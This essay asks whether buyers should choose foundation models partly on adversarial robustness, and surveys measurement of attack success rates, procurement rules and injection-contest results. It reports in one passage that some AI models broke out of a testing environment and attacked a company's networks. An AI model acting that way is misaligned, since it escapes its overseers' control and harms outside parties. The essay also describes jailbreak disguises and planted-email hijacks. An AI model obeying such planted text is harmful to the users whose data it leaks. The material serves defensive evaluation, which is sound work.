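# Should organisations choose foundation models partly on evidence of adversarial robustness?

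## What buyers choose between, and what robustness evidence is

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data. It can write, program, answer questions and operate software, and other organisations build products on it. Most companies and public bodies that use these models buy access from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or download a model that a developer has released, rather than train their own. They compare the candidates on ability and price.

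Buyers could also compare adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. The attacker may be a user who wants help the model is meant to refuse (a jailbreak), or a stranger who has hidden instructions in an email or web page that the model will read (indirect prompt injection). Developers, governments and security firms publish figures on both kinds of attack. People disagree about whether, and how much, those figures should affect an organisation's choice of model.

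### Developer, version and route

Buyers choose a model as well as a developer, since each developer sells several at once. In October 2026, Anthropic's range included Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model for high-volume work, and Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model. Buyers may be able to choose a pinned version, a dated snapshot that the provider promises not to alter, instead of a name that always points to the newest version. They also choose how to access the model, which determines much of its protection against attackers.

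Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, lists six ways to reach Claude Opus 5, for example, which was released in July 2026: the chat service claude.ai, the programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic's own API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model's training to refuse harmful requests applies on all six, but other protections may not. On claude.ai the model works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance. Customers who connect through the API start without those instructions, and in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where children or bad actors may be among the users. In many of its finished products Anthropic also runs probes, which inspect whatever a tool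 returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Some products add a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. An organisation that builds its own agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email or a browser, has to find out which of these protections it is getting.

A cloud reseller may add its own safeguards. Microsoft applies filters by default to the OpenAI text models it sells, covering hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, protected material and jailbreaks, and customers can reconfigure all of them. Microsoft calls the jailbreak filter "user prompt injection attack", which buyers could mistake for protection against instructions hidden in documents. That protection is a separate control called "document attacks", which does not appear in the list of defaults. Microsoft also offers an optional measure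 that re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. This measure is off by default, and it lengthens the text the customer pays to process. For some deployments, Microsoft lets customers turn content filtering off entirely, and may bill for it separately if they leave it on.

Who is responsible for the content filters can depend on the model as well as the platform that sells it. Microsoft also sells access to Claude, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Microsoft's machines, while the customer pays through a Microsoft account. A reply on Microsoft's question-and-answer site directs users to Anthropic's documentation for questions about screening for harmful content in Claude. Yet Microsoft also describes its default filters as applying to all models in the catalogue except audio ones. A buyer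 of Claude would do well to ask both companies which filters apply and who is responsible for them.

A developer can sell the same model with two different sets of safeguards. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is generally available and has the fuller safeguards, while Mythos goes mainly to approved customers whose cybersecurity or life sciences work those safeguards would obstruct.

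The remaining option is to download a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the model on the buyer's own machines. The buyer then relies on the model's training and any protections the buyer adds. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that anyone who controls the weights can retrain a model to remove its refusals. For a company that runs the model on its own servers, this may matter less than the fact that attackers can download the same weights, study how the model works internally, and practise attacks for as long as they need without being noticed. NIST also warns that a supplier can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that can survive further training by the buyer.

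### Two threats

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Someone asks a shop's customer-service chatbot to help build a fake bank login page, and the model refuses. The user then claims to be a novelist who needs the page for a scene, puts the request in code, or translates it into a language that the model's safety training barely covered, and this time gets the page. (A technique that works across many harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.) Most of the harm falls on the people who type their passwords into the page, who may never have heard of the shop. The shop risks embarrassment, and it risks more if the chatbot can reach its internal systems, since a user can also try to use an agent's tools to attack the database behind it.

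In indirect prompt injection the user has done nothing wrong. An employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of the messages contains hidden text telling the assistant to send recent internal communications to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the employer loses the data. The weakness underneath is an old one. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as a single stream of text, and NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, the decades-old trick of slipping database commands into a web form. The attacker need not know whom the attack will hit: as Anthropic notes, one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. Outsiders can suffer as well. The test cases that CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes include an agent that sends personalised scam emails to everyone its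 user is due to meet. (CAISI was the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It took the name CAISSI in 2026.)

Resisting jailbreaks and resisting planted instructions take different abilities. Against a jailbreak, a model has to recognise a harmful request however the user disguises it. A planted instruction is an attack because of who wrote it, and may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an invoice. So a model can do well against one and badly against the other, and how models rank can depend on which threat is tested. Figures that Anthropic published in October 2026 give a mild example. Given 112 harmful computer tasks, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% and Opus 5.5 refused 79.5%. On a test of hidden instructions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku and 1.0% against Opus. The first test is an imperfect proxy for jailbreak resistance, because it measures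 whether a model refuses harmful work, not how well it resists a determined user. The gap in refusals is also small, at three or four tasks in 112. But a buyer who looked only at refusals would think the two models about equal, or Haiku slightly better, and would miss a sevenfold difference in how often outsiders could hijack them.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that the name is a little misleading, because testers often count goals instead of attacks. They take a list of things an attacker might want, try each in one or more ways, and report the share they achieved. That share can depend as much on how many ways they tried, and how skilled they were, as on the model.

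Suppose a company tests an email assistant on 100 mailboxes, each containing a planted message with instructions to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. The figures are invented, and every row uses the same model.

| Attacker | Tries per mailbox | Filter for hidden instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a stock text copied from the web | 1 | Off | 1% |
| The same novice | 69 | Off | 50% |
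| Expert with a text written for this model | 1 | Off | 50% |
| The same expert | 1 | On, stopping 98 attacks in 100 | 1% |

The second row is simple arithmetic. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 69, this is 1 − 0.99^69, or about 0.50, so repeated tries alone raise the novice's chance of success from 1% to about 50%.

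The calculation assumes that all the mailboxes are equally weak. If one mailbox in the hundred always gives way and the other 99 never do, the attack success rate is 1% whether the attacker tries each mailbox once or 69 times. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, in general, two set-ups can have the same average success rate on one try and very different rates over many, depending on how the weakness is spread. So a buyer who knows only the one-try figure cannot work out what a patient attacker would achieve.

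Testers can also report the same run in two ways. For its coding tests, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, then publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. If 40 attempts succeeded, one in each scenario, the first measure would be 0.5% and the second 100%. Which measure matters more to a buyer depends on whether an attacker can keep trying and how much damage a single success would do. Some developers report a robustness score instead of an attack success rate, so higher is better. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.5 model does this.

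Testers also need a way to decide whether an attack worked. This can be easy when testing an agent, since a program can check whether the email was sent. Written answers are often marked by another AI model, called the judge, which can make mistakes. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the published rate will be *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). A judge that catches every real success but wrongly flags 5% of failures will turn a true rate of 1% into a reported rate of about 6%. Another model with the same true rate, but a style of answering that never leads the judge into error, will score 1% and look about six times as safe.

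### The evidence a buyer may meet

Evidence of robustness comes in several forms, and they differ mainly in who does the attacking and how hard they try.

- A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks that testers run unchanged against every model. The Opus 5 card reports one with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, the joint work of the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body), CAISI and several developers. Every model faces the same attacks, which makes comparison simple. But the attacks age, and Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because its models had come so close to the top score that it no longer told them apart.
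- In adaptive red-teaming, people or programs attack a particular model and change their methods according to how it responds. The effort varies enormously. One outside firm spent about 100 hours on the safeguards of Opus 5 and another about 16, so "external experts tested it" can mean very different things.
- Public competitions invite anyone to try. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one, hosted by Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. A crowd of that size brings more ideas than any single team, though what it finds depends on the scenarios the organisers set.
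- Bug bounties pay outsiders who report a way past a model's protections. They are good at turning up real weaknesses. A low count of reports is harder to read, because it may reflect a strong model or a small reward.
- System cards are where most buyers will meet the results of all the other methods. The developer chooses what goes in. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, some of them with the product's safeguards switched off and some on an earlier snapshot of the model.
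- Government bodies run tests of their own. CAISI has compared the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones on resistance to hijacking, and has worked with UK AISI to devise new attacks.
- The buyer can also test. AgentDojo, a free tool from researchers at ETH Zurich, sets an agent to work in a simulated office, bank, travel service or chat workspace, gives it a legitimate task, and plants a malicious one in the material it reads. The attack counts as a success if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI has published an improved version, to which a buyer with the staff for it could add attacks on its own kind of work.

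Not all robustness evidence measures how often a model fails. Red-teamers often aim only to show that a failure is possible, and one well-documented break does that without indicating how common such breaks are. Failing to find a break is also limited evidence that a model is robust. NIST cautions that evaluations describe a model at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck would discover.

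People who accept all of this still disagree about what buyers should do. Some think robustness should count when choosing a model, because models differ and, as CAISI argues, comparative testing can inform users about the risks of the ones they might adopt. Others would secure the surrounding system with limited permissions, filters and human approval, and choose the model on other grounds. This is in the spirit of NIST's advice to design as though the model "can and will produce malicious output" when malicious people have access to it. A third group distrusts the published figures, because Chouldechova and colleagues find they are often not comparable enough to support a ranking, and would have buyers run their own tests on the candidate models.

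## How governments and companies choose models now

Governments and companies consider attacks when they buy AI, but few of their rules and forms require sellers to show how often attacks on their models succeed. US agencies must collect documents that may or may not include these figures. In the European Union, developers of the largest models must test them against attacks, but they are required to report the results to a regulator, not to their customers. Companies say in surveys that security matters to them, but they could mean the model's behaviour or the safety of the data they send it.

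### What US agencies ask for

US federal agencies buy AI under two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), issued in April 2025, tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI in a timely and cost-effective way. It also encourages them to try out proposed systems before awarding a contract, where practicable. An agency could use such a trial to test how well the systems withstand attacks.

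The second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December. It mainly carries out an executive order against political bias in AI. An agency buying a large language model must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way for users to send feedback. Only the card is likely to contain evidence of resistance to attack. Vought notes that cards often cover identified risks, mitigations and benchmark scores. The agency can use the results of hijacking tests if the developer reports them in the card, as Anthropic does for Opus 5, but a card without them still meets the requirement.

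Agencies that want more can draw on a longer list of suggested requests. The list includes red-teaming, but as protection against "incidents of bias in generated output", and the suggested evaluations measure bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. Two other items are more relevant to adversarial robustness. An agency may ask what types of output the vendor's filters restrict, and it may ask a reseller which classifiers, system prompts and filters the reseller has added to another company's model. An agency buying Claude through Microsoft, for example, could learn from the answers which company filters what, but not how often attackers get past the filters.

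Vought gives the example of a model that summarises cybersecurity incidents for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks. Truthfulness will probably matter more for this tool than political neutrality. But the tool would also routinely process logs, emails and files that attackers had written, which makes it an obvious target for planted instructions. An agency could comply fully with the memorandum without checking whether the model follows such instructions.

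Vendors who would rather not share robustness results may point to another passage, in which Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An attack success rate is far less sensitive than model weights, since it reveals nothing about how the developer built the model. Sharing the texts of successful attacks is riskier, because anyone who obtained them could reuse them. An agency can avoid this risk by asking only for the success rate, the kind of attacker and the number of tries. An agency buying from a reseller may still get no answer because, as Vought acknowledges, what a reseller can provide depends on whether the original developer will cooperate.

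A footnote says agencies may use vendors' disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, so long as the solicitation (the document that invites the offers) includes the relevant evaluation factors. Robustness can therefore count in a federal purchase if officials plan for it before the offers arrive, though the memorandum doesn't require them to. An agency buying an email assistant could, for instance, announce that it will score each candidate on how often hidden instructions succeed with the vendor's normal protections switched on.

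The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter that implements M-26-04, explicitly mentions adversarial testing. Since May 2026, contractors who supply the department with AI have had to "protect against adversarial manipulation". Each system must be tested for security vulnerabilities and operational robustness before it goes into operation. At the government's request, the contractor must also describe the red-teaming and adversarial testing done before deployment. The letter makes these transparency duties material terms of the contract, so a contractor that refuses, and does not comply within a set period, may lose payment or have part of the system suspended.

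Even so, the department may not learn much about how robust a model is. Contractors must keep records of both methods and outcomes for bias, accuracy and the handling of ambiguous questions, but for adversarial testing they only have to describe what they did. A contractor could truthfully say that a specialist firm attacked the model for two weeks, without saying how many of the attacks worked. The letter says solicitations should set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but it doesn't call for one for resistance to attack.

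The mandatory security tests come before deployment, but by then the department may already have chosen its supplier. Earlier in the process, the office that wants the system must write an impact assessment that covers cybersecurity, normally before it issues the solicitation. A high-impact system also needs cybersecurity approval before the contract award. However, the impact assessment concerns the planned use, and an official could complete it without comparing models.

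The letter also has large gaps in its coverage. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Widely available commercial products may also be exempt if AI is only a minor element in them, and the department gives Microsoft Office as an example. If officials decide that an assistant inside an email program is a minor element, the exemption will cover one of the places where planted instructions are most likely to appear, because the assistant reads messages from strangers.

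### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 writing an AI clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March and, after strong objections from industry, a narrower draft in June. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause would take effect on 19 October, and that contracting officers could use it at once and add it to existing contracts. The clause is in practice GSA policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the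 law firm Wiley, GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, in an update due on 6 November.

GSA's final clause covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools when the language model is a material feature and handles government data. The June draft, by contrast, exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause is therefore more likely than the Energy Department's letter to cover an assistant that reads an official's documents and email.

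The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend use of the model at any time. The list does not mention resistance to attack, but an agency could reasonably test it as a matter of safety or declare it one of the other factors. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described the June draft as allowing unannounced assessments with benchmarks not disclosed in advance. This secrecy would be useful in a robustness test, because a vendor cannot prepare its model for attacks it has not seen.

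The scope of the government's testing is at least as important. Zava (2026) points out that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its own users. The contractor must make its best efforts to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. Zava's blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the clause to private buyers as a template. Because the same model can have different protections depending on how it is accessed, an agency learns more about its own exposure by testing the deployed system than from a developer's test of the bare model.

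But the clause gives an agency these rights only once it has a contract. The agency can then use a bad result to suspend a model or look for another. To use the result in choosing between candidates, it would need a trial period first, and Zava suggests trying out the testing route during a pilot for much the same reason. The clause also requires contractors to report certain later changes, including weakened guardrails, within seven days of identifying them. Contractors may be able to keep the model's workings private, though an attack from outside doesn't require access to them. The June draft expressly exempted contractors from disclosing source code, weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring observed.

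### What FedRAMP does and does not cover

Companies usually need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to sell cloud services to federal agencies. Buyers could easily mistake this authorisation for proof that the government has tested the model. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, describes FedRAMP as a common baseline of controls, documentation, incident response, continuous monitoring and third-party assessment. In its comments on GSA's March draft, it argued that the programme already gave agencies a mature way to evaluate AI-enabled services, and that special federal requirements might discourage the suppliers best placed to help.

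A test of adversarial robustness would not duplicate FedRAMP, though TechNet is right that duplicate assessments cost vendors money and slow agencies down. FedRAMP assessors examine how a provider controls access, protects data and responds to incidents. A provider can do all of this well and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in an email to forward an invoice to a stranger. The attacker would not need to break into the cloud service, because the assistant already has legitimate access to the invoice.

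A government authorisation for an AI service can reveal little about a particular model offered through it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise received FedRAMP authorisation in April 2026 at the Moderate level, which covers controlled but unclassified information. OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June and released it to the public on 9 July. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, federal customers had access one day later under the existing authorisation. A source familiar with the matter told the outlet that FedRAMP certifications apply to the cloud service offering. The assessment behind the April decision took place before OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6, and the day between public release and federal access was hardly long enough for another assessment. When OpenAI announced the authorisation, it said it would keep adding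 features through a FedRAMP process called Significant Change Notification.

The government had examined GPT-5.6, but not as a buyer. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI staggered the release at the government's request. The Commerce Department then cleared the models for wide release after weeks of testing, ending a preview. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) put the preview at about 20 vetted partners. An agency could infer from the clearance that officials had found the release acceptable, but not how GPT-5.6 compares with Claude or Gemini, or how often a hidden instruction would hijack an assistant built on it.

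By late July, staff across the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of the models. By then, a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were the attackers, so this was not a failure of adversarial robustness, but the reaction of FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, is a good guide to the programme's concerns. He called on developers to put serious cybersecurity resources into building and testing their models, and said of companies that are careless about information security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". His warning was about how companies run their systems, which is what FedRAMP assesses.

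Price is also a major factor in federal purchasing. Health and Human Services got its access through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates temporary discounts and admits only suppliers with FedRAMP certification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a new multi-year agreement with GSA that waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments. Officials may also have considered the quality of the models, but two conditions a vendor had to meet to reach a large number of federal users, a discount and a FedRAMP certificate, did not depend on how the model responds to attack.

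### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

British guidance comes closer to giving buyers the test results they need, though it is voluntary. The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) warns departments about prompt injection and tells them to make their AI services resilient to attack. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is more useful to buyers. Developers that adopt the code must test their models and systems for security before release, and the organisation that will run a system must test it again before deployment. The code also recommends that developers share their findings with that organisation to help it plan its own tests, but this is a "should" rather than a "shall", so even developers that have adopted the code don't have to do it.

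The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect it. Developers must describe the testing in technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act does not include adversarial testing in its separate list of what developers must tell companies that build products on their models, which covers such things as a model's intended tasks, architecture, accepted formats, licence and training data.

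A European company can build on a model whose developer is legally required to test it with attacks, yet have no right under the EU AI Act to see the results. The results might also be less relevant than the company hoped, because the Act directs this testing at systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A model that consistently refuses to help with a biological weapon may still follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a supplier's email. Many developers publish system cards anyway, and buyers in Europe depend on them about as much as buyers elsewhere.

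Customers are in a better position when they buy a finished high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The EU's AI Act requires the provider to make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The instructions must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for and the customer can expect. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit.

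Public bodies in the EU can also require robustness in their contracts. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists working with the Commission updated its optional model contractual clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. In the full version, the supplier promises an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. This promise is most useful when the buyer has specified the attacker and the test, because "appropriate" could otherwise describe almost any attack success rate.

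Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommends in its voluntary *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) that organisations release AI systems only after a security evaluation. The guidelines are written mainly for the organisation that owns the system, so a buyer would have to turn them into requirements for its supplier.

The instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Evidence of resistance to attack | Who gets it, and when |
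|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (US) | Invited, through trials of proposed systems | The agency, before award |
| M-26-04 (US) | Not required; agencies may make it a scoring factor | The agency, before award, if it asks |
| Department of Energy letter | Tests required; a description of adversarial testing on request | The department, mostly after award |
| GSA clause (US) | Invited, through the government's own tests | The agency, after award |
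| FedRAMP (US) | Omitted for the model; the cloud service is assessed | Agencies, before use |
| Cyber security code (UK) | Testing and sharing of findings, both voluntary | The organisation running the system |
| AI Act, largest models (EU) | Adversarial testing required | The AI Office, on request |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Tested level of robustness required | The customer, with the instructions |
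| Model clauses (EU) | A promise of robustness, if the buyer adopts the clauses | The public buyer, under the contract |
| Security guidelines (Singapore) | Evaluation recommended | The system's owner |

### What companies say, and what they do

Private buyers have no equivalent rulebook, and much of the public evidence about how they choose comes from investors with a financial interest in the findings. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The survey found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. Buyers often used public benchmarks to narrow their options, then tested models on their own data.

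This is some evidence that companies would care about robustness if they had good figures, but weak evidence that they consider it now. A chief information officer who ranks security highly may be thinking about where the data is stored, whether the developer trains on it, or who in the company can log in. A developer can satisfy all of these concerns, as well as FedRAMP, with a model that is easy to hijack. A survey would need a separate question about robustness to show whether it matters to companies.

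Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* drew on a survey of about 150 technical leaders. Only 11% had changed vendors in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing vendor and 23% had made no change. Menlo concluded that performance drove these decisions more than price did. Some caution is needed because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and also found it ahead of its rivals among business users, but the low rate of switching doesn't favour any particular vendor.

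If those proportions are typical, buyers mostly choose between models from the same developer, such as when they decide whether to upgrade or whether a smaller model will do. Robustness can matter just as much in these decisions as in choosing between Claude and GPT, since Haiku 5.5 proved much easier to hijack than Opus 5.5. A company that asks about attacks only when it signs with a vendor will miss this difference.

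Usage records avoid one weakness of surveys because they show what people did. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single interface. In *State of AI* (2025), it and one of its investors, Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) Price had little bearing on use. A model that cost 10% less had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, so developers evidently cared about other things. The records don't show whether resistance to attack was one of them. The most capable models might also be the most robust or the best known, and token counts can't show which of these qualities led developers to choose them. OpenRouter's customers can also change models with very little effort, unlike a bank that has spent three months negotiating a contract.

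A better test would look at what buyers do after news about robustness. For example, a respected evaluator might find that one of two similar models is much easier to hijack. If customers who build agents then switched to the other model, and customers who only summarise text did not, that would be good evidence that robustness affects choice. The surveys and the usage study were not designed to detect this. They show that buyers value performance and say they value security, but not how much robustness matters to them.

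### What security questionnaires ask

Many companies send suppliers a security questionnaire before signing a contract, and questions about attacks are most likely to come up there. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a set of 243 controls for AI systems and a questionnaire based on them. The questionnaire includes questions about how the supplier analyses adversarial attacks and protects its models against them. American universities use another form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, which gained a section on AI the same year. One of its questions is whether the supplier limits a language model's privileges by default.

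These are sensible questions, but they are mostly about whether the supplier has a practice, and a supplier can usually answer yes. An expert could hijack the invented email assistant from the previous section half the time, yet its supplier could truthfully state that it red-teams the model, analyses adversarial attacks and limits privileges. The supplier of an assistant that resisted the expert 99 times in 100 could give the same answers, so the buyer would receive two identical forms.

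Questionnaires work better for system-level controls. For example, a buyer can check in an afternoon whether an assistant can send email without a person's approval. Buyers can therefore learn a fair amount about the protections around a model but very little about the model itself. To learn more about the model, a buyer could ask how often attacks using hidden instructions succeeded, who carried them out, how many tries the attackers had, and whether the tests used the same protections the buyer will get.

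Even buyers who run their own tests may leave attacks out. Zava advises buyers to keep control of the test cases, run them against the service the business will use, and be ready to reject a model that fails. It would compare models on acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and the cost of each completed task. A model could do well on all of these measures and still readily follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in its input.

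## The case for counting robustness: models differ, and capability does not predict it

Buyers have reason to assess robustness separately because the models that do best on tests of accuracy, speed and cost are often not the hardest to attack. Attackers can hijack one model many times more often than another that does similar work, and the scores buyers already consult do little to predict these differences. Buyers who rent a model can't retrain it, so every product they build on it inherits its weaknesses. If two models suit the job equally well at about the same price, and one is ten times harder to hijack, the buyer gives up nothing by choosing that one.

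Much of the evidence for counting robustness comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest. In a 2026 comment on the contest, CAISI argued that comparative testing can inform users.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan ran the contest over three weeks in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare or finance, in 15 it worked on a software project, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The published success rates cover 37 scenarios because they exclude four from a pilot round.

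In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant writes the text of a marketing email in the inbox to try to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

Most scenarios used two judges, and an attack had to pass both to count. A computer program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the reply kept the attack hidden from the user. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the AI judge. Gray Swan also hid the models' names behind aliases that differed for each contestant, so nobody could target or spare a particular developer's models.

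Contestants broke every model at least once, but some much more often than others. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Success rates varied less between attack strategies. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, whose average success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for planting fake reasoning that the agent might take for its own.

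Two scoring choices affect these rates. First, about three-quarters of the attempts counted were trial runs that contestants never submitted for judging. Of the attacks they submitted, about 13% succeeded. Second, the rule on concealment excludes many attacks that did what the attacker wanted. When those are included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 1 to 3%. A company worried about leaked invoices should give more weight to these figures, because the invoice has been leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards.

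The gap also depends on the kind of agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.9% when it called tools. Dziemian and colleagues note that without the computer scenarios it would still have come last, but by much less. A buyer who wants an agent for one kind of work should look for results on that kind of work.

Contestants knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and they could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and which tools the agent had used. Real attackers, such as someone sending a malicious email to a company, usually have to guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked for the removal of filters that some providers apply by default. Both choices probably raised the success rates for every model, so they are a better reason to doubt the rates themselves than to doubt that Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack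 than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Uneven effort is a more serious problem for the ranking. Contestants could switch between models whenever they liked, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a model could look weak because a few gifted attackers happened to target it. Dziemian and colleagues reply that most models faced 130 to 160 different people, that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates, and that the order stayed largely stable as the number of attempts increased. This makes it unlikely that luck produced a seventeenfold gap. Luck could more easily explain small gaps, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, which buyers should treat as a tie.

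Most of the models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem in writing. Gray Swan did this to be fair to models that cannot reason this way, but many customers use reasoning, and it may change how a model responds to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three models that ran with reasoning on, so a lack of reasoning can't explain why it came last.

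Developers' involvement in the contest could have biased its results. They sponsored it together with UK AISI. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did notably better than most others, while Google, whose model came last, has no author on the paper. The hidden names and automatic judging would have made it hard to tilt individual results. The choice of scenarios is more open to influence, because a developer that helps design them may unintentionally suggest situations its models have already trained on. But Amazon also helped with the scenarios, and its Nova 1 Premier was one of the easiest models to hijack.

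### The same attacks on every model

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine per model in each scenario, and ran them against all the models. Three models could not process images, so they faced only the 2,449 attacks that did not need them. This also deals with much of the problem of uneven effort, since every model faced nearly the same attacks.

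The differences remained large, with attacks working 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Claude models again did best, followed by xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last, as its 45% rate was lower than those of Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier. Its last place in the contest may therefore have been partly due to who attacked it and how.

The researchers added Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and the attacks worked on it 16% of the time, about a third as often as on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the collection included 344 attacks that contestants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again when the researchers repeated them, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro without them would still be about 37%. Most of the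 improvement therefore looks real, and a buyer who had ruled out Google because of the contest would have been wrong about its next model.

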